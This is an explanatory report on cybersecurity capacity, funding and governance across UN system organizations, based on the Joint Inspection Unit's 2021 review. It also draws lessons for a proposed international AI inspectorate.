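# Cybersecurity capacity and funding gaps across UN system organizations

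## The UN system and the 2021 inspection of its cybersecurity

The United Nations (UN) system consists of the UN Secretariat, funds and programmes such as UNICEF, specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They hold refugees' personal data, staff medical records, intellectual property data and decades of political archives. In 2021 the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), the independent external body that reviews the system as a whole, published *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy, 2021), a study of how these organizations protect their data and networks. The study found that their defences varied greatly in maturity, that the vast majority complained of scarce resources, and that joint projects had a long record of stalling.

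Their findings also bear on proposals for an AI inspectorate, an international body that would check whether states and companies keep an agreement on artificial intelligence. Such a body would hold secrets that a top-tier state intruder would want, meaning one of the few state services able to mount long, well-funded operations that combine hacking, agents and physical access. It would probably also get its money, staff and legal standing in much the same way as existing international organizations, so their record is a sensible place to start.

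### Separate organizations, linked networks

The UN system has no single network because its organizations are managed separately. Each fund, programme and agency has its own budget, mandate, leadership and headquarters, according to the UN's guide to the system. Each also answers to its own governing body, an assembly, council or board of member states that directs it and approves its budget. The specialized agencies are legally autonomous, and some are older than the UN. The UN Secretary-General cannot, for example, order the head of WHO to replace an old server. He chairs a board of the organizations' heads, but it only coordinates their work.

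UN organizations are also funded separately. Assessed contributions, which member states must pay under an agreed scale, fund an organization's regular budget. Voluntary contributions are money that donors choose to give. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024) divides voluntary contributions into core funds, which the organization may use anywhere within its mandate, and earmarked funds, whose use the donor specifies. According to the United Nations, funds and programmes rely on voluntary contributions, while specialized agencies receive both assessed and voluntary contributions.

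Budgets vary widely across the UN system. Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* puts the system's total income at $68.3 billion in 2024. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination lists approved budgets for 2023 of $3.4 billion for the UN itself (excluding peacekeeping), $460.5 million for the IAEA, $75.3 million for the International Maritime Organization and $39.6 million for the International Trade Centre, a Geneva agency that helps small firms trade abroad. Some organizations count only administrative costs in these figures and others count everything, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The smaller organizations still face many of the same attackers as the larger ones.

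Although the organizations are managed separately, many share premises, data centres or servers, and Flores Callejas and colleagues describe how an intruder can exploit this. The intruder first gains administrator rights in one organization, then studies how its systems connect to another's, adapts tools to those connections, and enters the second organization's systems. Security specialists call this pivoting, and it is hard to detect because the traffic can look like normal exchanges between two partners.

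The inspectors concluded from this that the system is only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, this slightly overstates the risk, because the danger spreads through actual connections, and an agency with its own data centre and few shared accounts is less exposed to another agency's poor security. The argument also rests largely on the inspectors' interviews with security experts. But it does give each governing body a reason to care about security budgets that it does not control.

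### Who does the defending

Cybersecurity has no universally accepted definition. The inspectors used one from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for information and communications technology (ICT), and the vast majority of organizations confirmed that it reflected their approach. The definition sets out three objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that authorized people can reach it when they need it.

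For an inspectorate, data integrity would matter at least as much as secrecy, since a state that could secretly alter a measurement would have little need to steal it. The inspectors wrote separately to the heads of the UN organizations about this. The Joint Inspection Unit (2022) summarized their letter as a call to protect current and historical records from tampering.

The chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for an organization's information security. A CISO writes security policy, advises other departments on risk and investigates major breaches, so the job is as much managerial as technical. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors networks daily and responds to intrusions. To detect possible intrusions, it compares records from servers, laptops, phones and network equipment with threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their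 methods and the traces they leave.

An organization can run its own SOC, hire a company to run it, or buy the service from the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides shared computing services to UN organizations at cost. Security chiefs from across the system meet in the Information Security Special Interest Group (ISSIG), which can advise its members but not compel them.

### The inspectors and their review

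The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) began as a temporary body. According to its own history, the General Assembly made it permanent through a statute adopted in 1976 that took effect in 1978. The JIU has 11 inspectors, who can embarrass an organization but cannot give it instructions. The statute grants them "the broadest powers of investigation" over efficiency and the proper use of funds. An early United Nations text on the Unit envisaged inspectors who could arrive without notice and ask for any document, but who "should have no power of decision".

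Twenty-eight organizations, including the IAEA, are subject to JIU reviews. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty are not, although the UN lists both as related organizations. Both exist to verify that states keep a treaty, which is close to what an AI inspectorate would do, so the 2021 review leaves out two of the most instructive comparisons.

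Three inspectors ran the cybersecurity review with a small staff and an outside consultant. They sent two questionnaires to the participating organizations and read security policies, audit reports and the resolutions of governing bodies. They held 45 interviews with ICT and security officials and with senior managers. They later interviewed oversight bodies, UNICC, the chair of ISSIG and the UN department that protects staff and buildings. They also held a focus group with CISOs from city governments for a public-sector comparison from outside the UN. Other JIU inspectors and the participating organizations then commented on the draft, and the organizations could also correct factual errors. The information was current to May 2021. The International Trade Centre did not take part, so the totals cover at most 27 organizations.

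The inspectors decided from the start not to assess in depth whether any organization's technical measures were sound, rank the organizations, or score the maturity of each. They thought an organization would learn from a ranking how it compared with the others, but very little about whether it was safe.

The inspectors also faced limits they had not chosen. Organizations did not record incidents systematically, and those that kept records used different methods, so nobody could compare the numbers. Many considered their data on threats and responses too sensitive to share, and the inspectors published most results as totals without names. Because of the pandemic, every interview took place by video, and the inspectors suspected that some officials said less than they would have in person.

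A review like this can establish which arrangements exist, such as whether an organization has a security policy, whether its CISO reports to the head of ICT, and whether it buys a given service from UNICC. Documents support these facts, and the organizations had a chance to object to them. The review can also show that a complaint is widespread. It cannot show that a defence works, because that requires someone to attack the network with the owner's permission (a penetration test) or search it for intruders already inside.

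Self-assessment is least reliable for skilled intruders, whom an AI inspectorate would have most reason to fear, because they hide and officials can report only what they have noticed. The organizations told the inspectors that they had experienced the prolonged intrusions usually associated with state-sponsored groups, but a number of officials admitted that UN organizations lacked the capacity to determine reliably where an attack came from. Although the review is good evidence of how international organizations arrange and pay for their security, it is therefore poor evidence of how well they withstand a capable state.

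### The state of the defences in 2021

Most organizations rated their own capacity to respond to attacks as "average", and a third rated it "strong" or "very strong". They had no common scale, so their ratings may not be comparable. Based on what it knew of its clients' systems, UNICC rated the organizations' overall performance from "average" to "weak". UNICC is outside these organizations, but it also sells them security services, so it has some interest in rating them poorly.

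Flores Callejas and colleagues found large differences in maturity behind these ratings. Organizations that held politically sensitive data, or the personal data of vulnerable people, had generally started to build their defences earlier, and those with uncontroversial mandates followed more slowly. WHO moved faster because of public attention, and the International Civil Aviation Organization did so because of a conspicuous attack. Four organizations had barely begun to develop a security function. The inspectors attributed the differences to the kind of data held, the leadership's interest, the available money and years of uncoordinated software and equipment purchases.

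The organizations' technical defences were uneven. Two thirds said they had tools to monitor their networks, and 13 had a system that collects and analyses security alerts in one place. About a third neither managed nor protected mobile devices centrally, while much of the workforce was working from home because of the pandemic, often on private laptops. Seven said their field offices followed separate practices for managing devices. Only two mentioned encrypting laptops and phones, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Several also depended on ageing software, much of it designed for closed local networks and since exposed to attack by remote access and cloud computing.

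Organizations described the damage from past attacks as mostly minor, but the inspectors expected that many breaches had gone unnoticed or unreported.

### The recommendations

The inspectors made five formal recommendations:

1. The heads of the organizations should report to their governing bodies on their cybersecurity frameworks no later than 2022.
2. The governing bodies should consider those reports and give strategic guidance on improvements.
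3. The director of UNICC should seek to establish, by the end of 2022, a trust fund through which donors could pay for shared security services.
4. The General Assembly should take note of the proposed fund, no later than its seventy-seventh session (2022–23), and invite member states to contribute.
5. The Secretary-General should report to the General Assembly, no later than its seventy-eighth session (2023–24), on bringing physical security and cybersecurity closer together.

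The inspectors also made 35 informal recommendations, which appear in bold type throughout the text. These cover matters such as the review of old software, security training for all personnel and the case for a SOC. One of the most ambitious ideas in the document, a basic level of protection that every organization in the system would have to meet, is an informal recommendation with no deadline and nobody in particular assigned to it. None of the five formal recommendations requires an organization to appoint a CISO, spend a given sum or submit to an independent technical test, and an executive head could comply with the first by writing a report.

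Organizations can decline recommendations from the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU). According to the JIU, they accepted 72 per cent of the recommendations in its system-wide reports between 2013 and 2020 and implemented 76 per cent of those they accepted, so about 55 per cent were implemented overall. These figures rely on what the organizations themselves entered in a tracking system. In an article for its sixtieth anniversary, the JIU wrote that implementation tends to improve when member states discuss the recommendations and ask for updates, but it gave no figures to support this.

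The Secretary-General referred the cybersecurity review to the General Assembly in June 2022 (United Nations, 2022). At an earlier meeting, the inspectors had asked member states' delegates to set aside enough time for the organizations' reports, request more information where they needed it, and take the organizations' concerns seriously "with a view to providing them with the resources they need" (Joint Inspection Unit, *JIU and DMSPC co-host event on Cybersecurity*).

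## How much UN organizations spend on cybersecurity and where the money comes from

UN organizations have no reliable total for what they spend on cybersecurity. Flores Callejas and colleagues quote an estimate from the record of a 2018 meeting of ISSIG, the forum of UN security chiefs. It put ICT at less than 1 per cent of UN spending and information security at less than 1 per cent of ICT spending, "compared to an industrial average of around seven per cent".

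On this estimate, an organization that spends $1 billion a year would spend less than $10 million on ICT and less than $100,000 on security. If it spent 7 per cent of a $10 million ICT budget on security, it would have $700,000. A security budget of $100,000 would not pay for one average post in the UN Secretariat's ICT office. That office had $26.8 million for 178 posts in 2025, or about $150,000 each, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

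### Testing the estimate

The estimate does not make clear whether "United Nations spend" means the Secretariat's regular budget, the Secretariat together with its peacekeeping missions, or the whole system. The choice matters because aid money lowers the ICT share of spending without making anyone less safe. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year, including $5 million (5 per cent) on ICT. If a donor then gives it $900 million to buy food, the ICT share falls to 0.5 per cent, even if the agency keeps the same computers and the same people to look after them.

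The 7 per cent figure is also ambiguous. It most naturally means the security share of an ICT budget, as the calculation above assumes, but it could mean the ICT share of total spending. In that case, the $1 billion organization would be about $60 million short on ICT, and the record would contain no benchmark for security spending.

For the Secretariat, the first half of the estimate no longer matches the published budget. The Secretary-General's revised proposal for 2026 included $47.8 million for the ICT office, about 1.5 per cent of a regular budget of about $3.24 billion. The $47.8 million excludes ICT spending by other offices, such as those in Geneva and Nairobi, and $34.7 million for 2025–26 from a separate account that pays for headquarters support to peacekeeping. The 2018 meeting may have used a wider base, or the share may have risen since.

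The second half is harder to check because the tables for the ICT office divide its money into posts, contracts, equipment and similar items, with no line for security. One per cent of the 2026 proposal would pay for about three average posts ($478,000), and seven per cent would pay for about 22 ($3.3 million).

Staffing provides a rougher check on the estimate for smaller organizations. An agency that spends $100 million a year and employs one full-time security officer for $150,000 spends 0.15 per cent of its total on security, 15 times the estimate's ceiling of 0.01 per cent. At least 16 organizations told the inspectors that they had dedicated security staff, though sometimes only one part-time person. The estimate is therefore probably too low for the smaller of these organizations.

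The estimate also looks low for the whole system. With the system's 2024 income at $68.3 billion, it would mean that all UN organizations together spend less than $6.8 million a year on security. The fees that UNICC, the shared computing centre, charges for its security services provide a partial check. Organizations pay these fees on top of the cost of their own staff and software, so if the fees alone came close to $6.8 million, the estimate would have to be wrong.

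The security chiefs who met in 2018 knew their budgets well but had reason to want larger ones. The inspectors surveyed the organizations and concluded, as the meeting had, that system-wide figures were "elusive". The estimate is reasonable evidence that security chiefs thought their share was very small, but it is a poor basis for setting budgets.

### Why the money is hard to count

UN organizations generally do not give cybersecurity a separate budget line. An officer's salary may appear under personnel, a firewall under equipment and a monitoring contract under operating costs, and some of this spending may fall outside the ICT budget. Flores Callejas and colleagues found one organization that had spread a large part of its ICT money across the budgets of departments with their own ICT capacity. Several organizations, but not all, separate one-off investments from running costs, and some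 keep investment money in a separate capital fund.

The inspectors also distinguished between direct and indirect costs. Direct costs include staff, contractors, hardware, software licences, subscriptions to threat intelligence and services from UNICC or private companies. Indirect costs arise mostly after an attack, when an organization brings in extra people to restore its services, fixes the weaknesses the attack exposed and loses working time while its systems are down. These costs can be large, but they are easy to miss in the accounts. If 500 people cannot work for three days, the organization still records their pay as ordinary salaries.

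Comparisons of cybersecurity spending between organizations can mislead. An organization that hires a company to monitor its network has a contract that anyone can find. Another may give the same job to two ICT employees alongside their other duties, and its accounts will show no security spending.

The inspectors concluded that a reliable total would be nearly impossible to produce and not worth the effort. That is fair for the whole system, since the organizations' accounts differ so much. It is less convincing for a single organization, because its governing body cannot easily notice a cut to security spending without knowing how much is spent. The UN already budgets separately for the physical protection of its staff and buildings. The United Nations' *List of documents relating to the proposed programme plan and budget* for 2027 has a section for safety and security but none for cybersecurity,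 which falls mainly under the ICT office.

### Regular budgets, donors and special funds

Most organizations pay for cybersecurity mainly from their regular budgets. Some combine regular and voluntary funding, and very few rely on voluntary funding alone. Regular funding is more predictable, which helps an organization keep a security team. Voluntary funding can be more flexible, and the inspectors thought some donors might like to earmark money for security. But monitoring has to continue after a grant ends, so a donor who pays for new equipment may leave the organization with running costs it cannot afford.

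UNICC has since proposed a cybersecurity fund like the one the inspectors recommended. It argues that states have their own reason to pay, because an attacker who breaks into a UN organization may also obtain data the organization holds about them.

According to the inspectors, regular budgets may cover too short a period for cybersecurity investments that take several years, and may be too slow to fund an urgent response to a new threat. For example, the Secretariat completed its first proposal for the 2026 budget by May 2025, when a committee of member states discussed the planned work, but the General Assembly did not adopt the budget until 30 December. If the ICT office had discovered a serious weakness in June, it would probably have had to move money from other work or wait until January.

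The Assembly has a procedure for emergencies. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on unforeseen and extraordinary expenses alongside the 2026 budget. However, this procedure does little for a project that needs steady funding for four or five years.

A few organizations use special funds to fill this gap. WHO has one for ICT infrastructure, while the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the IAEA have funds for major corporate projects. Such funds help only if the governing body's rules let the organization hold money for long enough and release it quickly. If a fund covers all corporate projects, a security project may also have to compete with the others. A special fund is probably better suited to replacing an old system than to paying analysts, whose salaries continue indefinitely.

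Some ICT units also charge other offices for their services, but UN rules limit what they can save from these fees. According to the United Nations' *Financial reports and audited financial statements* (2025), the Secretariat's policy is to recover the full cost of a service without profit, and no fund's balance should exceed one year of expenses. At the end of 2024, the Secretariat was still reviewing $73 million in old balances, including $13.5 million from ICT services. Some of the money under review had come from the regular budget and might have to go back to member states, so the ICT office could not simply treat such a balance as a reserve for security.

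### More money, but not enough people

Most organizations told the inspectors that their security funding had risen between 2015 and 2020. Staffing did not rise to match. The organizations still felt the shortage of resources most in staff and in-house expertise, ICT infrastructure, and replacing obsolete software. Some had to choose which groups of employees to train.

One organization said the cost of protecting itself had tripled over two biennia (four years). That is an increase of about 32 per cent a year, which few public budgets could sustain for long. The inspectors did not name the organization or give its starting figure, so the increase could, for example, have been from $200,000 to $600,000 or from $5 million to $15 million.

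An increase in security funding may also come at the expense of other ICT work. If the governing body does not allow the total budget to grow, an organization may pay for a new monitoring system with money meant for replacing old software. Its security budget then grows, but its network can become easier to attack because the old software stays in use. Flores Callejas and colleagues doubted that such transfers could continue for long. They also worried that even growing budgets were falling behind as attackers became more skilled and the organizations came to depend more on computers.

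The inspectors suggested that poorer organizations consider open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which usually has no licence fee. Good open-source tools exist for detecting intrusions, investigating incidents and sharing threat intelligence. The inspectors acknowledged that someone still has to install and maintain them. This limits their value to organizations that mainly lack skilled staff.

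The inspectors also advised executive heads to support each funding request with a risk assessment and a business case setting out the investment's costs, benefits and risks, and the likely cost of not making it. Governing bodies had generally been more willing to pay when they received a convincing case, and the inspectors cited the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Labour Organization, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and WIPO as examples.

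These examples do not show that the documents themselves were decisive. ICAO had suffered a conspicuous attack, which may have persuaded its members more than any business case could. An organization that has not had a public scandal has a harder task because it must estimate what attacks would cost, and many organizations did not systematically record even the attacks they had already suffered.

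### Does more spending mean better protection?

The inspectors warned governing bodies not to judge security by the size of the budget. They cited the technology advisory firm Gartner, which had argued that cybersecurity spending does not reflect the level of protection. Attempts to express the right amount as a percentage of an ICT budget had also produced nothing useful. The inspectors thought that where the money goes matters more, and the organizations' answers suggested that they set their priorities inconsistently.

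Cybersecurity spending can be a poor measure of how well an organization is protected. An organization can buy an expensive monitoring system and leave its alerts unread, while switching off an unneeded old server costs much less and removes a way in for attackers. The percentage of the ICT budget spent on security also depends on other ICT spending. If an organization halves its spending on laptops and leaves security spending unchanged, that percentage rises without making the organization any safer.

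The inspectors recommended the Sherwood Applied Business Security Architecture, which WIPO already used, as a better way to set priorities. The organization lists what its work requires, such as keeping certain records secret, then links every requirement to at least one security measure and makes sure every measure can be traced back to a requirement. This reveals gaps in the defences and measures that may be wasting money. The inspectors admitted that the method was somewhat complex and needed a good deal of tailoring, which makes it hardest to use for organizations with few specialists.

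The method also does not specify how strong each measure should be. Encryption and a locked server room might keep data secret from ordinary criminals but not from a top-tier state intruder. The inspectors wanted governing bodies to state explicitly how much risk they would accept and to fund security accordingly. Without that decision, two organizations could follow the same method and reach very different budgets.

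The argument that spending does not measure protection is strongest for organizations that already have competent staff and basic tools. If one of them spends $3 million a year and another $4 million, the difference is little evidence of which is safer. The argument is weaker for the four organizations that had barely begun to develop a security function. An organization with nobody to investigate alerts needs money to hire someone before it can benefit much from better priorities. The inspectors partly accepted this, since they also wrote that organizations must fund their defences properly if they are serious about protection.

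A very small security budget is a warning sign, although a large one does not prove that an organization is well protected. If the $1 billion organization in the 2018 estimate really spent less than $100,000 on security, it could not have afforded a full-time security team, however it set its priorities.

### Unpaid dues and the cash shortage

An approved budget authorizes the Secretariat to spend, but the cash arrives when member states pay their dues, and many pay late or not in full. In the United Nations' *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the draft resolution that accompanied the budget, the General Assembly urged all members to pay "on time, in full, and without conditions".

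Auditors measure this problem with a cash ratio, which is the available cash divided by the bills soon due. For the regular budget and related funds, the ratio was 0.69 at the end of 2022, 0.11 at the end of 2023 and 0.31 at the end of 2024. The United Nations reported that the Secretariat borrowed a record $606.9 million from its reserves during 2024. It finished the year with about $350 million in cash, enough for roughly five weeks of spending, and only because it had restricted hiring and delayed purchases.

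These measures can weaken cybersecurity even when the approved budget stays the same. If an analyst leaves during a hiring freeze, the post remains in the budget but nobody does the work. Delayed equipment purchases can keep old, vulnerable devices in use. The freeze was still in force in May 2025, when a delegation asked how long it would last, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2025) on that month's budget discussions. An AI inspectorate that depended on dues would face the same danger, and a state under inspection could weaken the inspectorate's defences by paying late.

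Most other UN bodies that the auditors examined had enough cash at the end of 2024. On 20 January 2025, however, a major government donor announced a temporary suspension of foreign aid, which created a different problem for bodies that depend on donors. Thirteen UN entities reported the announcement in their accounts as a significant event. UNHCR and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, were heavily exposed because this donor owed them a large share of the money they were still expecting. The inspectors had cited UNHCR as an example of an organization that persuaded its governing body to pay for security, but such support helps less if donors then stop paying.

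### The 2026 cuts

In March 2025 the Secretary-General launched the UN80 Initiative, a programme to reorganize the UN and reduce its costs. At first it barely affected the Secretariat's ICT office, whose regular budget stayed at $55.4 million in the original 2026 proposal. In May, one delegation told a committee of member states that continued investment in information security was "prudent". It also wanted the ICT office to use UNICC more and avoid duplicating UNICC's services. However, the committee's chair reminded delegates that resources were outside the committee's mandate.

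In September, the Secretary-General proposed cutting the office's regular budget by 13.6 per cent. The office would lose 26 of its 178 posts, and another 12 would move from New York to Valencia and Bangkok, where costs are lower. The following table compares the approved 2025 budget with the September proposal, in millions of dollars.

| Spending by the Secretariat's ICT office | 2025, approved | 2026, proposed in September 2025 |
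|---|---:|---:|
| Posts | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| Other staff costs | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Contractual services | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| General operating expenses | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Furniture and equipment | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Consultants, travel and supplies | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 55.4 | 47.8 |

The office faced slightly smaller cuts than the Secretariat as a whole, whose budget was to fall by 15.1 per cent and posts by 18.8 per cent. Most of the reduction was in posts and general operating expenses, while spending on contractual services rose slightly from 2025.

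The United Nations named ICT security among the functions that the office would reduce or reorganize. To limit the damage, the office would set priorities by "operational needs and risks". Outsiders could not easily tell how large the security cut was, because the budget had no line for security and the table of abolished posts listed their grades but not their duties.

The office said that a lack of resources would delay the completion of a project to move its devices to a cloud-based system for checking who is logging in, though it still called the project a priority. The new system would make stolen passwords less useful to an attacker. It would also allow the office to check each request for access, even one from inside the network, which would make it harder for an intruder to move from one system to another. Until the project was finished, the office would rely on existing controls,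 such as asking users for a second proof of identity as well as a password.

Some of the other savings could also affect security. The UN office in Vienna planned to keep its computers and other equipment for longer, which may leave it with devices that manufacturers no longer update. The ICT office planned to close or combine data centres, which would leave it with less equipment to defend. It also expected this to improve its ability to recover from a disaster.

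The September figures were proposals that the Assembly could still change. On 30 December, the Assembly adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion, compared with the $3.715 billion the Secretary-General had originally proposed, according to IISD. This was more than the $3.24 billion proposed in September, partly because the September proposal did not yet include adjustments for inflation and exchange rates.

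In its resolution on the 2026 budget, the Assembly accepted most of its expert budget committee's advice but made several changes, including keeping the post of chief data protection and privacy officer, which had been due for abolition. Delegates could defend this post because the budget papers named it. They would have found it much harder to defend a security analyst whose job appeared only as one of several abolished posts at the same grade.

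The Assembly also assumed when setting the budget that 10.3 per cent of professional posts would be vacant. If the Secretariat applied this rate evenly, the budget would fund about 74 of the 83 professional posts proposed for the ICT office. The number of budgeted posts can therefore overstate how many people an office can afford to employ.

The ICT office again has its own section in the proposed budget for 2027, which the Assembly is due to consider in late 2026. The Assembly has decided to stop adjusting the regular budget for inflation and exchange rates from 2027, until it reviews the annual budget cycle at its eighty-third session (2028–29). So if the office's contract prices rose by 5 per cent, it would have to find about $740,000 elsewhere in its budget, roughly the cost of five average posts.

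## Security staff, reporting lines and oversight

The effect of a security budget depends partly on who does the work and whether others have to follow their advice. Flores Callejas and colleagues found that 16 of 26 organizations had dedicated security staff in January 2021, although one of these, the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), was still recruiting its CISO. In the other 10, ICT officers handled security alongside their other duties.

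The organizations within each group differ widely. Some of the 16 had a whole unit under a CISO, while others had a single expert. Among the 10, the UN's environment programme, its drugs and crime office and its trade and development body follow the Secretariat's security policies, so they have some support from a larger organization. The Universal Postal Union is an independent agency and has to write its own policies.

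Part-time cover is a problem for correcting software flaws because researchers find new ones in common programs almost daily. Each time, someone has to check whether the organization uses the program, then test the correction and install it in every office. More than half of the organizations had some system for managing this work, but several looked for flaws only once a year or less, which can leave a new flaw open for nearly a year or longer.

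Security chiefs generally held grade P-4 or P-5. The UN's professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, with two director grades above them, so these chiefs are experienced specialists but rank below the people who run departments. A P-4 who wants to stop an unsafe project may have to persuade or overrule a director two or three grades higher.

Organizations relied heavily on consultants, contractors and outside companies, and six were paying UNICC for a CISO's services. Some officials said the worldwide shortage of experienced practitioners was one of their biggest difficulties. The inspectors accepted that outside help was unavoidable but preferred permanent staff to a succession of temporary ones. Organizations have less power to discipline contractors than staff, and only about half had made security training compulsory for non-staff personnel.

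Even permanent specialists need regular training to keep their skills current. Most organizations offered their ICT staff some training, usually without long-term goals. The inspectors wanted a protected training budget so that employees would not have to keep up on their own initiative. They also suspected that most differences in staffing reflected what each organization could afford rather than what it had decided it needed.

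### Who watches the network

Some organizations had built their own SOCs, while others bought the service from a company or shared a centre through UNICC. Some had a "virtual" SOC, in which ICT employees in different teams each did part of the job. Others mixed these models, typically keeping strategy and oversight in-house and paying an outside provider for daily monitoring, especially where it had to continue day and night.

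The main argument for an internal security operations centre (SOC) is control. Its analysts can see the organization's laptops and phones directly and fix dangerous settings immediately. They also know how colleagues normally work, which helps them notice an intruder who has entered through a partner organization's network.

The main argument against an in-house security operations centre (SOC) is cost. Many UN organizations could not afford a full SOC, and the inspectors thought that some did not face enough risk to justify one. Complex attacks are also infrequent and irregular, so specialists hired to handle them may have little to do for months and may then be hard to retain. An outside provider can share its specialists among many clients and spend more on research.

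With outsourcing, the provider's employees may see sensitive data, and the organization may know little about them. The provider may also disclose little about incidents, offer a standard service that doesn't suit the organization, or become hard to replace. The inspectors listed cost as both an advantage and a disadvantage, which is fair because a contract can be cheaper than an in-house team at first but become expensive once the organization depends on it.

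An organization that outsources its computing remains responsible for the consequences of an attack, but its internal auditors may lose the right to check the systems. For cloud services, the inspectors therefore advised organizations to consult their auditors before signing a contract, write inspection rights into it and demand independent evidence that the provider meets recognized standards.

The inspectors asked executive heads to consider a SOC and to be able to justify their decision either way, but did not recommend one model for every organization. They thought even a very small team could help by giving the organization one place to coordinate the response. The mixed model looks the most practical for a medium-sized organization, provided the organization keeps enough expertise to notice when the provider is doing a poor job.

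A few organizations used more than one security operations center (SOC) so that outside providers never handled their most sensitive data. An AI inspectorate could similarly hire a company to monitor its payroll and public website while its own staff watched the systems that hold inspection records. This would work only if the two networks were properly separated, because otherwise an intruder could enter through the website and move on to the records.

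### Reporting to the head of ICT

In 23 of the 26 organizations, the person responsible for security reported to the head of ICT or an equivalent official. The exceptions were the following:

- At ICAO, the civil aviation agency, the CISO reported to the head of administration.
- At UNOPS, which manages projects for other organizations, the CISO reported to the chief finance officer and director of administration.
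- At WIPO, the intellectual property agency, one official ran both physical and information security and reported to an assistant director general.

The CISO usually reports to the head of ICT. This creates a conflict of interest, because the head of ICT has to deliver services quickly and cheaply, while the CISO has to point out risks that may slow them down. For example, an office may need a new database by March, but a test in February finds a flaw that will take two months to correct. The head of ICT decides whether to postpone the launch but will also be blamed for the delay, and the executive head may never hear that postponing was an option.

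However, separating the two functions has drawbacks. ICT departments have much of the technical knowledge that security depends on, and they often run the response to an attack by disconnecting servers, restoring backups and resetting passwords. A second chain of command could slow that response. The inspectors also worried that security officers with too much influence might be so cautious that they stopped an organization from doing its work. International standards do not settle whether the two functions should be separate.

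Changing the CISO's reporting line can also replace one conflict of interest with another. All three exceptions reported to officials in charge of administration or finance, not directly to the executive head, and those officials have their own reasons to keep costs down.

Flores Callejas and colleagues concluded that a CISO's place in the organization chart matters less than the ability to address executive management independently. They recommended a committee that includes all the relevant departments, and cited WIPO and ICAO as good examples. Some organizations had made the CISO a formal member of the committee that manages corporate risks, and the inspectors heard good reports of this.

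This position is sensible but incomplete, because a CISO who needs the head of ICT's permission to brief the executive head does not have independent access. A written right to brief the executive head directly would help, as would a rule that nobody in ICT may edit the CISO's risk reports. Keeping security within ICT is easiest to justify during an attack, when speed matters most, and hardest to justify when managers approve new systems or set budgets. An organization could therefore let ICT respond to attacks and still have its CISO report on risks to someone outside ICT.

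An AI inspectorate would have another reason to consider WIPO's arrangement, which integrates physical security and cybersecurity. A top-tier state intruder might bribe a cleaner to plug a device into a computer, and if separate departments handled guards and networks, each could miss half of the attack. The inspectors found only one other organization that had truly integrated the two, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which treated both as part of a wider plan for surviving crises.

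### Security rules and ISO 27001

A CISO's authority also depends on written rules. Seventeen organizations had cybersecurity policies, four were drafting them, and three relied on their general ICT rules. Some of the policies were written well before the pandemic made remote work routine. The International Labour Organization's dated from 2010 and the Secretariat's main directive from 2013.

Many organizations based their rules on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An organization that follows it assesses its risks, chooses security measures (called controls) to deal with them, and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". An outside auditor can then certify that the organization meets the standard, and it has to pass an independent audit every year to keep the certificate.

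A network of UN ICT officials endorsed the standard for the UN system in 2011, and ISSIG reaffirmed this in 2017. By 2020 most organizations had obtained a certificate, planned to get one or followed the standard informally, though apparently only six were certified. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Food Programme had usefully written a matching policy for each technical control they had chosen.

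Supporters of certification said it gave governing bodies and partners reliable assurance, and that the annual audit encouraged improvement. Critics thought it cost too much and rewarded organizations for describing themselves favourably. The inspectors did not insist on certification or on one standard for the whole system. They thought ISO 27001 best suited larger organizations with ample resources, and that a more practical set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, worked well for small and medium-sized ones.

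A certificate is modest evidence of good security. An organization that holds one is more likely to have listed its risks and had an outsider check the paperwork. However, the organization itself decides which threats its defences should withstand, as it does under the Sherwood method for setting priorities.

### Weak enforcement

Few security policies set out specific penalties, and organizations rarely applied those that existed. The ordinary disciplinary process was slow and expensive, so managers used it only for serious misconduct. Some policies required little more than informing the offender's manager.

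After repeated warnings, the IAEA temporarily withdrew a person's access to its information systems. Its policy required that people know the rules before they could be penalized, and its executive head supported the measure. The inspectors thought such support was essential. They also wanted other organizations to reward staff who reported incidents or admitted their own unsafe behaviour, since harsh penalties could encourage people to hide mistakes.

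Security officers complained that employees could ignore even compulsory training without consequences. Managers of aid programmes and other substantive work often saw security rules as an obstacle. Some departments and field offices used free file-sharing accounts or built their own applications without asking the ICT department. A CISO cannot easily protect systems they do not know about, but the inspectors also saw these habits as a healthy sign that staff wanted to innovate.

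Organizations send staff fake phishing emails to test whether they will click on a suspicious link, and results generally improved over time. Some security officers considered a failure rate of about 5 per cent acceptable, which would mean 100 people clicking in an organization of 2,000. An attacker may need only one of them, so training can reduce everyday fraud but will not keep out a patient state intelligence service.

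The Secretariat has also tried to make its leaders responsible for cybersecurity. Since 2020, the Secretary-General's performance agreements with senior officials have included it. The inspectors welcomed this but did not examine whether it changed the officials' behaviour.

### Auditors and governing bodies

Internal auditors mainly check whether an organization follows its own rules. External auditors focus on its accounts but sometimes also examine its management. Audit and oversight committees advise the executive head and governing body on the biggest risks. All three had paid some attention to cybersecurity in the five years before the review, though few internal audits had dealt specifically with it.

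Only a few organizations had internal auditors who specialized in ICT, and most hired outside experts when needed. No audit committee had cybersecurity in its terms of reference, and only four appeared to have a member with specialist knowledge.

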